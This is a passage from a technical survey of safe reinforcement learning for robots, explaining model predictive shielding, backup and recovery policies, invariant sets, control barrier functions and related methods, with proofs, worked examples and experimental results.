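If the shield rejects the action, the next state is $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi_b(x_t))$. Because $x_t$ is recoverable, the backup policy takes the robot from $x_t$ through safe states into $\mathcal{I}$ in $k$ steps, where $k \le N-1$. If $k \ge 1$, then $x_{t+1}$ is on that path with $k-1$ steps left, so it is recoverable. If $k = 0$, the robot is already in $\mathcal{I}$. The backup policy keeps it there, so $x_{t+1}$ is also recoverable, which completes the induction.

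*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) reduces the argument to two facts: recoverable states are safe, and the backup policy keeps the agent within the set of recoverable states.

The backup policy can take over at any step and for any reason, and the robot stays safe, because the safety proof does not depend on why an action was rejected. An action can therefore be rejected because its simulation takes too long, and Bastani suggests adding a time limit for this where necessary. The robot loses some progress, but its current state is recoverable, so the backup policy can rescue it.

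The proof also requires little of the recovery policy, the part of the backup policy that drives the robot into the invariant set. Bastani even allows it to be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the shield simulates it before every decision. Only the behaviour inside the invariant set needs a proof in advance. A bad recovery policy makes fewer states recoverable, so the shield intervenes more often.

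A shield that rejects every action also satisfies the theorem. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) make this point about a closely related design in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, so they prove a second theorem. It shows that the advanced controller, which corresponds to the learned policy, always acts if three conditions hold. The advanced controller's commands must never lead to a state without a safe way out, the backup controller must find a safe way out whenever one exists, and the checking module must accept every safe plan. Real systems seldom fully meet the last two conditions, so some unnecessary interventions are normal.

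### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on five assumptions, and if any is false, the robot can hit the wall even when the shield works as designed.

Model predictive shielding assumes that the robot starts in a state from which the backup policy can keep it safe. If someone switches the shield on when the robot is 0.9 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, the robot hits the wall at about 0.63 m/s even though the backup policy brakes from the first step. This assumption is usually easy to satisfy by starting the robot at rest, with nothing touching it.

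The original method requires known, deterministic dynamics, which Goodall names as a key limitation. If the model assumes brakes of 2 m/s² but worn brakes deliver only 1.8 m/s², the shield accepts the acceleration at 1.31 m from the wall, and the robot hits the wall at about 0.66 m/s even though it brakes at every later step. With random disturbances, such as gusts of wind or patches of slippery floor, a single simulation shows only one possible future. It therefore can't establish that a state is recoverable, as Li and Bastani explain in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019). Shields for noisy systems are instead designed to give a high probability of recovery.

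A longer simulation gives model errors more time to grow. According to the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), predictions may become less accurate as the backup manoeuvre gets longer. A designer can shorten the simulation by computing a larger invariant set in advance, but that computation becomes intractable for complex robots.

The tutorial also warns that a robot may leave the safe set between the moments the simulation checks. At 2 m/s and ten steps a second, the simulated positions are 20 cm apart. A round robot 40 cm wide could overlap a 4 cm table leg by 2 cm as it passed, without touching it at either of the two nearest simulated positions. The tutorial describes such approximations as good enough for most practical purposes. Smaller time steps or a safety margin around obstacles make the problem less likely, and a margin derived from the robot's speed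 can rule it out.

Bastani assumes that the robot perceives obstacles accurately as it drives, though it does not need a map in advance. If the wall is 10 cm closer than the sensors indicate and the robot accelerates at a measured distance of 1.31 m, it hits the wall at about 0.62 m/s. The simulation must also correctly predict each obstacle's position at every future step, which is trivial for a wall but hard for a pedestrian.

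The final set $\mathcal{I}$ must be invariant, because the simulation stops as soon as the robot reaches it. If a robot comes to rest on a ramp where its brakes can't hold it, the shield counts this as a successful recovery, but the robot then rolls backwards into whatever is behind it. The $k = 0$ case of the proof relies entirely on this invariance.

Some robots have unstable resting points. A pole balanced exactly upright, for example, stays there in the model, but the slightest push topples it. For such systems, Bastani replaces the resting point with a region around it and uses a balancing controller that provably keeps the robot inside. The controller must keep the same target while stabilising the robot, because the proof for each region holds only for one fixed target.

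The check must finish before the robot needs its next action. If the check runs late and the robot repeats its last action, that action hasn't been verified for the new state. A robot that accelerates at 1.31 m and, because of one late check, accelerates for a second step hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s. A time limit prevents this by switching to the backup policy, as long as the timer works and the backup policy can compute its action in the time that remains.

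Mehmood and colleagues remove even that last condition. At every step, their backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the advanced controller's command and ends in a manoeuvre such as stopping at the side of the road. The checking module simulates the sequence. If it is safe, the module stores it in place of the old one, and the robot carries out its first command. If the sequence fails the check, or if either controller or the check is too slow, the robot continues with the last verified sequence. A backup controller that crashes or proposes nonsense therefore can't cause a collision. Their safety proof uses the same kind of induction as Bastani's, but it assumes a safe stored sequence at the start instead of a recoverable state.

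### Rapid switching

In the wall example, the robot brakes, accelerates and brakes again within three tenths of a second. Control engineers call this chatter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* lists its drawbacks, including extra wear on motors and brakes, interruptions to other equipment on board and an unpleasant ride for passengers.

Bastani wanted to avoid making the robot come to a full stop after every intervention, so the learned policy regains control as soon as its action passes the check. Chatter is a side effect of this design, which the tutorial calls unlatched. In a latched system, the backup policy keeps control until a separate release condition holds, such as the learned policy's actions passing the check ten times in a row. Feng and colleagues' lower threshold for handing control back is another such condition.

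A designer can latch the shield so that the backup policy stays in control after it takes over. The proof still holds, because it allows the backup policy to act for any length of time. However, the backup policy then also acts at many steps where the learned policy would have been safe. The tutorial also mentions blending the two controllers' actions as the robot nears the boundary of the safe region. This would be smoother, but the theorem doesn't cover a blended action unless the shield also simulates its consequences.

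### Safe actions that the shield rejects

The check can reject actions that are not dangerous. Suppose a pillar stands 1.1 m ahead of a robot moving at 2 m/s, and the learned policy has begun to steer around it. If the robot turned for one step and then braked without steering, it would still hit the pillar, so the shield rejects the turn. After half a second of turning, the robot might be heading past the pillar and could then brake safely.

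Kim and colleagues attribute this to model predictive shielding testing only one switching time. It checks whether the backup policy could take over after one step, so its decision depends on the backup policy's manoeuvre rather than on what the learned policy would do after that step. A related method called gatekeeper tests many switching times and lets the learned policy continue if any of them works. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the learned action in every state where model predictive shielding does, and it may accept it in others. However, gatekeeper has to simulate the learned policy for longer, so it also depends on accurate predictions of what that policy will do.

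When the shield rejects an action, the backup policy determines what the robot does instead. In an example by Banerjee and colleagues, the robot stops in front of an obstacle it could have driven around. To avoid this, they replace the fixed backup action with a planned one where possible.

### Experiments with a balancing pole and a simple vehicle

Bastani tested the shield in simulation on the cart-pole, a standard problem in which a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged on top. The learned policy was a small neural network trained to move the cart to the right. To be safe, the pole had to stay within 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, of upright. The backup policy combined a second network, trained to bring the pole upright, with a balancing controller that then held it there. The horizon was 100 steps.

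Both networks trained on runs of 200 steps. Bastani then tested the system on 100 random runs of that length and 100 of 1,000 steps. Without the shield, the learned policy was completely safe on the short runs, but only 45% of the states it visited on the long runs were safe. Almost every long run could still have ended in failure, because the figure counts states rather than runs and a fallen pole tends to stay down. The cart had moved further right than it ever had in training, and the network behaved erratically there.

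With the shield, every state was safe on both tasks, but the cart covered less distance. On the long runs, the shield eventually rejected all of the network's actions and left only the balancing controller acting, so the pole stayed up but the cart stopped making progress. Without the recovery network, the cart did not advance at all, because the shield accepted only actions that led directly into the invariant set. On the long task, a horizon of 25 steps already gave a large improvement, and 75 steps did about as well as 100.

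The cart-pole is a balancing problem with no obstacles, so these results are not evidence about navigation. In a second experiment, which is closer to navigation, a simplified vehicle had to drive past two round obstacles whose sideways positions varied between runs. Without the shield, 97% of the states it visited were safe. When Bastani increased the obstacles' radius from 0.05 to 0.2 without retraining the policy, that share fell to 42%. The shielded vehicle was safe 100% of the time in both settings. However, even with the small obstacles, the backup policy permanently stopped the vehicle in about half of the runs, probably because an obstacle blocked its path. With the large obstacles, the backup policy was in control almost all the time.

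In both experiments, the simulated robot followed known, deterministic dynamics, and the shield had access to the true state and the obstacles' positions. The theorem predicts perfect safety under those conditions. The experiments confirm that the algorithm works as intended and can keep the robot safe when the learned policy fails badly, but they do not test whether the theorem's premises would hold on a real robot.

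## What makes a backup policy safe

The safety theorem for model predictive shielding holds only if the backup policy can bring the robot into an invariant set and keep it there. Designers usually use a recovery policy to bring the robot to a safe resting condition, such as standing still, and a holding policy to keep it there. Only the holding policy needs a proof in advance, because it can run indefinitely, so no simulation can cover everything it will do.

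### Stopping, hovering and circling

Bastani builds the invariant set from safe equilibrium points. An equilibrium point is a state $x$ and an action $u$ for which $f(x, u) = x$, so the robot stays in the same state as long as it repeats the action.

For a wheeled robot on a level floor, every obstacle-free position at zero speed is such a point. The recovery policy brakes, and the holding policy keeps the brakes on. Once stopped, the robot needs only the space its body occupies, although a person can still walk into the robot.

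A quadcopter can hover. Its recovery policy tilts it against the direction of travel until it stops, then levels it. Staying in place requires constant correction, because a small uncorrected tilt makes the quadcopter slide sideways. Hovering also lasts only as long as the battery, so a backup policy that has to work for longer must include a landing.

A fixed-wing aircraft needs air moving over its wings to stay up, so it can't stop in flight. Because its position is part of its state, no state in flight satisfies $f(x, u) = x$. But an invariant set only requires the aircraft to stay within the set, and the states along a level circle can form one if the whole circle is free of obstacles. The circle's radius is $v^2 / (g \tan\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the bank angle and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. At 15 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 40 m, so the recovery policy has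 to reach a clear area more than 80 m across, or a larger one if wind pushes the aircraft off the circle.

A ground vehicle's safe condition can also be one in which it keeps moving. In a simulated motorway test by Kim and colleagues, the backup policy steers a car into a designated backup lane instead of stopping it in traffic.

### Why holding alone is not enough

If the wheeled robot has a holding policy but no recovery policy, its only recoverable states are those in which it is already at rest. Any action that sets it in motion leads to a state outside this set, so the shield rejects the action. The robot stays safe but never leaves its starting point. For the same reason, Bastani's cart made little progress without its recovery network.

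A recovery policy adds the states from which the robot can still come to rest. In Kim and colleagues' formulation, the recoverable set equals the invariant set when no time is allowed for recovery, and it grows as the allowed time increases.

The set also grows if the recovery policy has better manoeuvres. Suppose a robot 40 cm wide is heading straight for a pillar 20 cm wide and can brake or swerve at 2 m/s². At speed $v$, it needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop. To swerve past, it has to move 30 cm sideways, which takes about 0.55 seconds, so it covers roughly $0.55v$ metres. Braking takes less distance than swerving at 1 m/s (0.25 m compared with 0.55 m), but more at 4 m/s (4 m compared with 2.2 m). If the recovery policy can do both, the learned policy can keep a speed of 4 m/s until the pillar is a little over 2.2 m away, as long as the robot has room to stop after the swerve.

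If a new recovery policy can rescue the robot from every state the old one could and from some others, then in any given state the shield will accept every action it accepted before, and perhaps more. The shield will usually intervene fewer times per run, but not always, because the robot may now go to different places.

### Certifying a region around an unstable resting point

A robot with an unstable resting point, such as the cart-pole, needs a region around that point and a controller that provably keeps the robot inside it. Bastani constructs both with standard tools from control theory.

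The controller is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). Let $x$ and $u$ be the differences from the resting state and the resting action. Close to the resting point, a linear model $Ax + Bu$ predicts the next state well. The designer chooses a cost $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$ for each step, which penalizes deviation and effort. For the linear model, the policy with the lowest total cost over an unlimited future is $u = Kx$, and a computer can find the matrix $K$ quickly. The total future cost from $x$ under this policy is $V(x) = x^\top P x$ for another computable matrix $P$. This cost is zero at the resting point and rises in every direction.

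The candidate region is a level set, $\mathcal{G}_\varepsilon = \{x : V(x) \le \varepsilon\}$. The LQR lowers $V$ at every step in the linear model, but the real dynamics are nonlinear, so $V$ may rise far from the resting point. The designer wants the largest $\varepsilon$ for which every state in the region is safe and $V$ never rises from any of them. A robot that starts in the region then stays in it, which means the region is invariant.

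Testing sample states can't prove this, because the region contains infinitely many. Bastani assumes that the dynamics are polynomial and that linear inequalities $a_i^\top x \le b_i$ describe the safe states. If the true safe set has a more complicated shape, the designer can choose a smaller set of this form inside it. The computer then looks for polynomials $\lambda$ and $\mu_i$ that are never negative and satisfy, for every $x$,

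$$V(x) - V(f(x, Kx)) + \lambda(x)\,(V(x) - \varepsilon) \ge 0,$$

$$b_i - a_i^\top x + \mu_i(x)\,(V(x) - \varepsilon) \ge 0.$$

Inside the region, $V(x) - \varepsilon$ is zero or negative, so the terms with $\lambda$ and $\mu_i$ cannot raise the totals. Since the totals are at least zero, $V$ does not rise and the state is safe. Outside the region, these terms are positive and can offset a rise in $V$, which doesn't matter there.

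Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is intractable in general. Bastani instead requires the polynomial to be a sum of squares, such as $x^2 - 2x + 2 = (x-1)^2 + 1$, which can't be negative. Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation, can search for such a polynomial efficiently. Some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, so the search may find a smaller region than necessary, but that region is always valid.

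A one-variable example can be checked by hand. Let $x$ be how far a robot leans, and let its next lean be $1.1x + x^3 + u$. Without correction, any lean grows. With suitable costs, the LQR is $u = -0.6x$, which makes the next lean $0.5x + x^3$. $V$ is proportional to $x^2$, so we can use $V = x^2$. $V$ does not rise as long as $0.5 + x^2 \le 1$, which gives $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a largest lean of about 0.71. The polynomial $\lambda(x) = 1.5x^2 + x^4$ proves that this region works, because it makes the left side of the first condition exactly zero for every $x$. From a lean of 0.8, just outside the region, the next lean is 0.91 and the robot falls over. If the safety requirement were a lean of at most 0.6, the second condition would reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.36.

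The certificate proves that, in the model, the holding policy keeps the robot safe forever from every state in the region. It does not prove that the robot returns to rest, and in the example, a robot that starts at the edge of the region keeps the same lean forever. The two conditions also do not include the motor's limits, so the proof fails if $Kx$ exceeds the force the motor can produce. Since $Kx$ is linear in $x$, a designer can add these limits to the list of linear inequalities.

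If the dynamics are not polynomial, the certificate is only approximate. The cart-pole's equations contain sines and cosines, and Bastani replaced them with a degree-five polynomial that matches them closely near the resting point. Bastani acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee no longer holds, because the certificate applies to the polynomial rather than to the cart-pole, but argues that the approximation is accurate enough for the robot to be safe in practice. This is convincing for a pole that must stay within 0.15 radians of upright, where the degree-five approximation of the sine is off by less than a billionth, but it would be less convincing for a robot that swings through large angles. A designer could restore the proof by calculating the largest possible error and requiring the predicted next state to lie inside the region by at least that margin.

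### Why a recovery policy can be a neural network

A car's recovery policy can brake hard, but a running legged robot has no obvious equivalent. For such cases, Bastani trains the recovery policy by reinforcement learning. In each training run, the learned policy first controls the robot for a random number of steps. If the resulting state is safe, the recovery policy takes over and receives a reward for reaching the invariant set, or otherwise a penalty that grows with the robot's distance from the nearest resting point. The recovery policy is therefore trained on the kinds of states in which the learned policy is likely to leave the robot.

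A network trained this way may fail in many states, but it doesn't need a proof that it works everywhere, because the shield simulates its recovery before accepting an action. If the model is exact and the network is deterministic, the real robot would follow the simulated path exactly, so the network only has to work along that path, which the shield has already checked.

This argument no longer holds if a learned estimate of risk replaces the simulation. The safety proof requires every accepted action to lead to a recoverable state, and an estimate can only make that likely. A single wrong acceptance may leave the robot in a state from which the backup policy can't recover. If a robot makes ten decisions a second and one in 10,000 is a wrong acceptance, it enters an unrecoverable state about every 17 minutes on average.

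### Recovery RL

Replacing the simulation is still attractive when nobody has an accurate model, for example when a robot works directly from camera images. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, proposed an early and influential design for this situation, in which both the recovery policy and the check are learned. A network called a safety critic estimates

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^k\, c_{t+k}\right],$$

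where $c$ is 1 in a state that violates a safety requirement and 0 otherwise, and the run ends at the first violation. If the estimate for the learned policy's action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Its training goal is to make the same estimate as low as possible.

The critic needs examples of violations to learn from, so the researchers collected these first. In a simulated maze, a simple controller repeatedly drove the robot into the nearest wall, producing 10,000 recorded steps, 1,163 of them with violations. The researchers trained the critic and the recovery policy on this data before the learned policy started, and both then continued to learn alongside it.

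The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ makes distant violations count for less. In the maze it was 0.5 and the threshold was 0.15. Even with a perfect critic, an action that leads to a certain crash three steps later would score only $0.5^3 = 0.125$, and the switching rule would accept it.

The Recovery RL paper compares methods by the number of successes per violation during training. Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method on six simulated tasks, and about three times better on a surgical robot arm that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. These improvements are relative to other methods, and the paper leaves formal guarantees to future work.

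Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded which controller was acting at each violation. In the maze, the recovery policy was in control for 83% to 86% of violations, depending on the version. In a task where a gripper had to pull out one block without toppling others, the figure was 95% to 98%. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was too weak to avoid it. On the surgical arm the figure was zero, so the critic had failed to detect the danger every time. Simulation with an accurate model would prevent both kinds of failure.

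### Simulation and risk estimates compared

Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, tested both kinds of check with the same learned backup policy. Their robot is an arm on a fixed base, so the results apply to navigation only by analogy. In simulation, the arm had to avoid a space station and an asteroid on fixed orbits, balls thrown from random directions, or a person reaching for random points without regard for the robot.

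The backup policy was trained from random starting states and rewarded for keeping the arm's parts away from obstacles and each other. Training raised the share of two-second runs without a collision from 38–51% to 91–94%. The share could not reach 100% because a collision was unavoidable from some starting states.

To test the shield, the researchers replaced the learned policy with random actions. Without the shield, these led to a collision after about three seconds. The shield simulated each action followed by 20 steps (two seconds) of the backup policy, and rejected the action if the simulation included a collision. The table shows the average time until a collision, with the share of rejected actions in brackets. It also includes an older design whose backup policy only brakes.

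| Obstacles | Braking | Learned backup, unpredictable obstacles | Learned backup, predictable obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station and asteroid | 13.9 s (9.7%) | – | over 2,000 s (7.5%) |
| Thrown balls | 21.3 s (8.2%) | 160.3 s (7.1%) | 164.7 s (7.5%) |
| Person | 31.9 s (7.1%) | 72.3 s (4.5%) | over 2,000 s (4.3%) |

The learned backup policy produced fewer collisions and fewer interventions than braking in all three settings. A larger recoverable set should have this effect, but the check for braking also used a shorter horizon, which may explain part of the difference. Predictability mattered just as much, as the time until a collision rose from 72 to more than 2,000 seconds when the simulation was given the location the person would reach for.

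Perfect prediction hardly helped with the thrown balls. Kiemel and colleagues require the simulated recovery to be collision-free for 20 steps, but not to end in an invariant set. No such set is available among the balls, because a later ball can reach the arm wherever it goes. A recovery can therefore pass the check and still lead to a collision just after the simulation ends. In this design a short horizon makes the robot less safe, whereas in Bastani's it only makes the shield more conservative. With the orbiting objects, cutting the horizon from 20 steps to one reduced the time until a collision to 6.8 seconds.

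The 20-step simulation took two to five times as long as the motion it was checking, which is too slow for a real robot. The researchers therefore trained risk networks on recorded simulations. Each recording consisted of a random action followed by 20 steps of the backup policy, and was labelled by whether the arm collided. The complete system with a risk network needed less than a fifth of the available time and steered a real arm among simulated obstacles.

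With one of these networks as the check, an arm trained to reach for targets collided about every 420 seconds among the orbiting objects and every 96 to 191 seconds beside the person. An arm trained to drop balls into moving hoops, with the same backup policy and risk network, went more than 20,000 seconds without a collision in both settings. The thresholds may have differed, but the gap suggests that, unlike with exact simulation, safety depended heavily on the task the policy had learned.

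### RECREG

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) try to regain a guarantee for robots with random and possibly unknown dynamics. Their switching rule is a probabilistic version of the recoverability check. It accepts the learned policy's action if the probability of ever violating the specification would be below a limit $\varepsilon_t$ were the robot to take that action once and then follow the backup policy forever. Recovery RL's critic instead estimates the risk of continuing with both policies, so it can rate a harmless action as dangerous because the learned policy is likely to act unsafely later. RECREG also trains its backup policy to minimise the probability of ever violating the specification, counting late violations as much as early ones.

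By the main theorem, the risk over the whole run is at most $\varepsilon$ if the backup policy alone has a risk below $\varepsilon$ from the start and the limits $\varepsilon_t$ sum to at most $\varepsilon$. This bound appears too low by up to a factor of two, because the two risks can add up. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The shield rejects the first learned action, and the backup action that replaces it has a 0.9% chance of failing. If the robot survives, the shield may later accept a learned action with a risk of almost 0.9%, which brings the total to nearly 1.8%. A designer can keep the total risk within 1% by using 0.5% for each condition.

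The theorem also assumes that the shield calculates the probabilities correctly. RECREG has three ways to get them. The exact mode has all the transition probabilities, the model-based mode estimates them by counting outcomes during training, and the model-free mode learns the risk directly.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested all three modes on a small version of Pac-Man with 8,124 states, where the agent had to collect food worth one point and avoid a ghost. The target was to avoid the ghost in 99% of runs. The exact mode avoided it in 99.7% and collected the food almost every time. The model-based mode avoided it in 98.4%, but with an average return of only 0.06. The model-free mode (listed in the results as RECREG) had a return of 0.91 but avoided the ghost in only 89.4% of runs. The last two modes also had to learn their backup policy, while the exact mode calculated the best one, so errors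 in the risk estimate may not explain the whole gap.

A separate theorem gives the model-based mode a high-probability guarantee once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. With the paper's settings for Pac-Man, this requires more than ten trillion tries of each action in each state. The model-free mode has a guarantee only in the limit of unlimited training.

For robots that navigate from camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli use a neural network that learns to predict the robot's next observation. The shield uses this model to simulate 512 possible 30-step futures, so the shield's guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. In a simulated navigation task, the shield cut a simple vehicle's violation rate from 5.6% to 0.5%, while its return fell from 22.2 to 17.3. For a vehicle that was harder to steer, the violation rate fell from 8.4% to 0.4% and the return from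 17.4 to 7.6.

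## Replacing an action compared with correcting it

A model predictive shield can only accept the learned policy's action or replace it with the backup policy's. In the earlier wall example, with the robot 1.30 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the shield rejected an acceleration of 1 m/s² and made the robot brake at 2 m/s² instead. But a slightly gentler acceleration of about 0.9 m/s² would have been safe, because the robot could still have stopped just before the wall.

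A filter that corrects actions searches for this value. If $\mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is the set of actions that keep the robot safe from state $x$, the robot carries out

$$\underset{u \,\in\, \mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}(x)}{\arg\min}\ \|u - \hat\pi(x)\|,$$

the safe action nearest to the learned policy's proposal. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) calls this boundary projection. A safe proposal passes unchanged, and an unsafe one moves to the edge of the set, which here runs from −2 to about 0.9 m/s². If an action combines a speed and a turning rate, the designer also has to decide how to weigh one against the other, and this choice can determine whether the robot slows down or swerves.

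The main methods differ in how they find safe actions. A designer can compute them for every state in advance, so that the robot only has to look them up. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, timed this for a car model with three state variables. Computing the largest possible safe region beforehand took 37.3 seconds, and correcting an action then took 0.5 ms. But they say this computation can handle at most four or five state variables, and the sum-of-squares method at most eight to ten.

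### Predictive safety filters

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid the advance computation by planning at every step. Their predictive safety filter looks for a sequence of $N$ actions that solves

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \|\hat\pi(x) - u_0\|$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = x,\quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\quad x_i \in \mathcal{S},\quad u_i \in \mathcal{U},\quad x_N \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{end}}.$$

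Here $\mathcal{U}$ contains the actions the motors can produce. The terminal safe set $\mathcal{S}_{\text{end}}$ contains states from which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The robot carries out $u_0$ and solves the problem again from its new state. Only the first action has to be close to the learned policy's proposal, and the remaining actions show that a safe continuation exists.

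A shield simulates one fixed recovery, while this filter can use any recovery the optimisation finds. For example, it can steer around a pillar even if nobody has designed a recovery policy for that.

Each plan also provides most of the next one. In the wall example with $N = 12$, the plan is to accelerate at about 0.9 m/s² for one step and then brake for eleven. After the first step, the eleven braking actions still bring the robot to rest in front of the wall, and braking for one more step completes a new twelve-action plan. Whenever the terminal set is invariant, the next plan can be built the same way, by dropping the action just carried out and adding one from the terminal controller. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

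Wabersich and Zeilinger allow terminal sets that are not invariant, as long as the robot stays safe after leaving them. In their test, a motor has to swing a hanging pendulum upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. The terminal set contains states in which the pendulum is within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and moving at up to 30 degrees per second, and the terminal controller switches the motor off. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is still swinging outwards leaves this set, although it stays within the permitted range. The filter may then be unable to find a full-length plan at the next step. If so, it solves the problem with $N-1$ actions, which the rest of the old plan satisfies, and continues to shorten the horizon if necessary. If the horizon reaches zero, the robot is in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

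All this assumes that the robot ends up exactly where the model predicts. For a model learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits on the later steps of the plan to leave room for prediction errors. With their settings for the pendulum, the terminal set of a 20-step plan is 38% smaller, so the limit of 30 degrees becomes about 18.5. The controller learned to swing the pendulum up within eight short training runs without breaking the limits, while the same learning method broke them without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

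Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that small violations of the assumptions can still leave the filter without a feasible plan. They add a second optimisation problem that permits constraint violations but penalises them. This problem always has a solution, and following that solution brings the system back towards states where the original problem is feasible. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the old plan may also no longer be safe one step later if the constraints change with time or with what the robot observes.

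### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function replaces the search for a plan with a condition on the current action. It is a function $h$ of the state that measures a safety margin and is negative in every dangerous state. The filter permits an action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes under that action, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. A common choice is $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$. With $\kappa$ = 2 per second, a margin of 1 m may shrink at up to 2 m/s and a margin of 10 cm at up to 20 cm/s. A margin of zero may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative.

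The distance $d$ to the wall is a poor choice of margin. It shrinks at the robot's current speed whatever acceleration the robot chooses, and it can still be positive when the robot can no longer stop. Chen and colleagues instead subtract the braking distance, which gives $h = d - v^2/2b$ for a robot that brakes at $b$. This is the spare room from the earlier wall example. The inequality then becomes

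$$u \le b\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 1.30 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the robot has 30 cm of spare room. With $\kappa$ = 2 per second, it has to brake at 1.4 m/s² or harder, so the filter chooses 1.4 m/s². The filter would already have limited the learned policy's acceleration at 2.5 m from the wall, whereas the shield accepts that acceleration until 1.31 m. The robot therefore slows down earlier and more gently with the filter than with the shield, but the filter changes actions that the shield would have allowed.

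A larger $\kappa$ postpones the correction. With $\kappa$ at 10 per second, the filter accepts the full acceleration of 1 m/s² at 1.30 m from the wall. If the robot holds that acceleration for 0.1 s, it uses more than its 30 cm of spare room and can no longer avoid the wall. The inequality guarantees safety only if it holds at every instant, so a robot that makes ten decisions a second needs a smaller $\kappa$ or an extra margin.

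In many robot models, $\dot h$ depends linearly on the action. Finding the nearest permitted action is then a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear inequalities. Computers solve small quadratic programs in well under a millisecond. With several obstacles, the action has to satisfy several inequalities at once. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a system for fast drone flight, corrects the commanded velocity for up to 24 nearby points one at a time, in two rounds, instead of solving for all of them together. According to the paper, the result may not satisfy all the constraints at once. For example, where two walls meet at an acute angle, correcting for one wall can point the drone back towards the other.

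Finding a suitable $h$ is harder. Some action within the motors' limits must satisfy the inequality wherever $h \ge 0$, or the quadratic program has no solution. According to Chen and colleagues, some designers avoid the problem by assuming the robot can change its velocity instantly. This may work at low speed but generally does not for fast robots.

### A margin from a simulated backup policy

Backup control barrier functions obtain $h$ from a simulation. Let $\varphi_\tau(x)$ be the state the robot would reach from $x$ by following the backup policy for a time $\tau$. Let $h_{\mathcal{S}}$ and $h_{\mathcal{I}}$ be functions that are zero or positive exactly in the safe set and in the invariant set. The margin is

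$$h(x) = \min\left\{\min_{0 \le \tau \le T} h_{\mathcal{S}}(\varphi_\tau(x)),\ h_{\mathcal{I}}(\varphi_T(x))\right\}.$$

$h$ is the smaller of two margins, the smallest safety margin along the simulated recovery and the margin by which the recovery ends inside the invariant set. States with $h \ge 0$ are the recoverable states for a horizon of $T$. For the robot at the wall with a backup policy of full braking, the smallest distance along the recovery is $d - v^2/2b$, so this filter also brakes at 1.4 m/s².

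To apply the inequality, the filter calculates how each point on the simulated path would shift if the robot's current state changed slightly. It does this by solving a second set of equations during the simulation, so the equations of motion must be differentiable. The quadratic program has one constraint for each sampled point on the path.

This program always has a solution when $h \ge 0$, because the backup policy's action satisfies its constraints. A robot that follows the backup policy moves along the path the filter has simulated, so the margins at the points on that path do not change. At the end of the path, the invariant set ensures that the last constraint holds for a suitable $\alpha$. The filter chooses the permitted action nearest to the learned policy's, so the robot doesn't have to take the backup action.

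The backup policy affects how restrictive the filter is, as it does in shielding. In a lane-keeping example, Chen and colleagues found that the region with $h \ge 0$ was smaller than the largest possible safe region. When they made the backup policy steer more aggressively and bring the car to a stop, the two regions almost coincided. For the car model, each decision took 1.4 ms for simulation and 3.6 ms for solving the quadratic program. For a quadcopter with 16 state variables, too many for either method of computing a region in advance, the times were 4.9 ms and 28.3 ms.

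*Braking within Barriers* (2025) identifies finding a valid backup controller and invariant set as the main difficulty for vehicles with limited braking. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles part of this search by training a backup policy to reach a certified set safely from as many states as possible. It then projects the learned policy's actions onto those that the backup policy makes safe.

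### Committing to the learned plan

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou introduced gatekeeper, the method mentioned earlier that tests many switching times, in 2023. In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025), gatekeeper builds candidate trajectories at each planning step. Each candidate follows the learned policy's plan until some switching time and the backup policy after that. A candidate is valid if it stays safe until the backup policy reaches the invariant set. Gatekeeper commits to the valid candidate that deviates least from the learned plan, usually the one with the latest switch. If no candidate is valid, the robot continues with the trajectory it committed to earlier.

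Suppose the robot is 3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. Accelerating at 1 m/s² for 0.5 s and then stopping takes 2.69 m, while accelerating for 0.6 s and then stopping takes 3.07 m. If gatekeeper tests switching times 0.1 s apart, it commits to accelerating for 0.5 s and then braking. At 1.30 m, no candidate that starts by accelerating is valid, and only braking remains in the committed trajectory. Gatekeeper therefore acts exactly like model predictive shielding in this example, because a policy that keeps accelerating towards a wall never makes a later switch safer.

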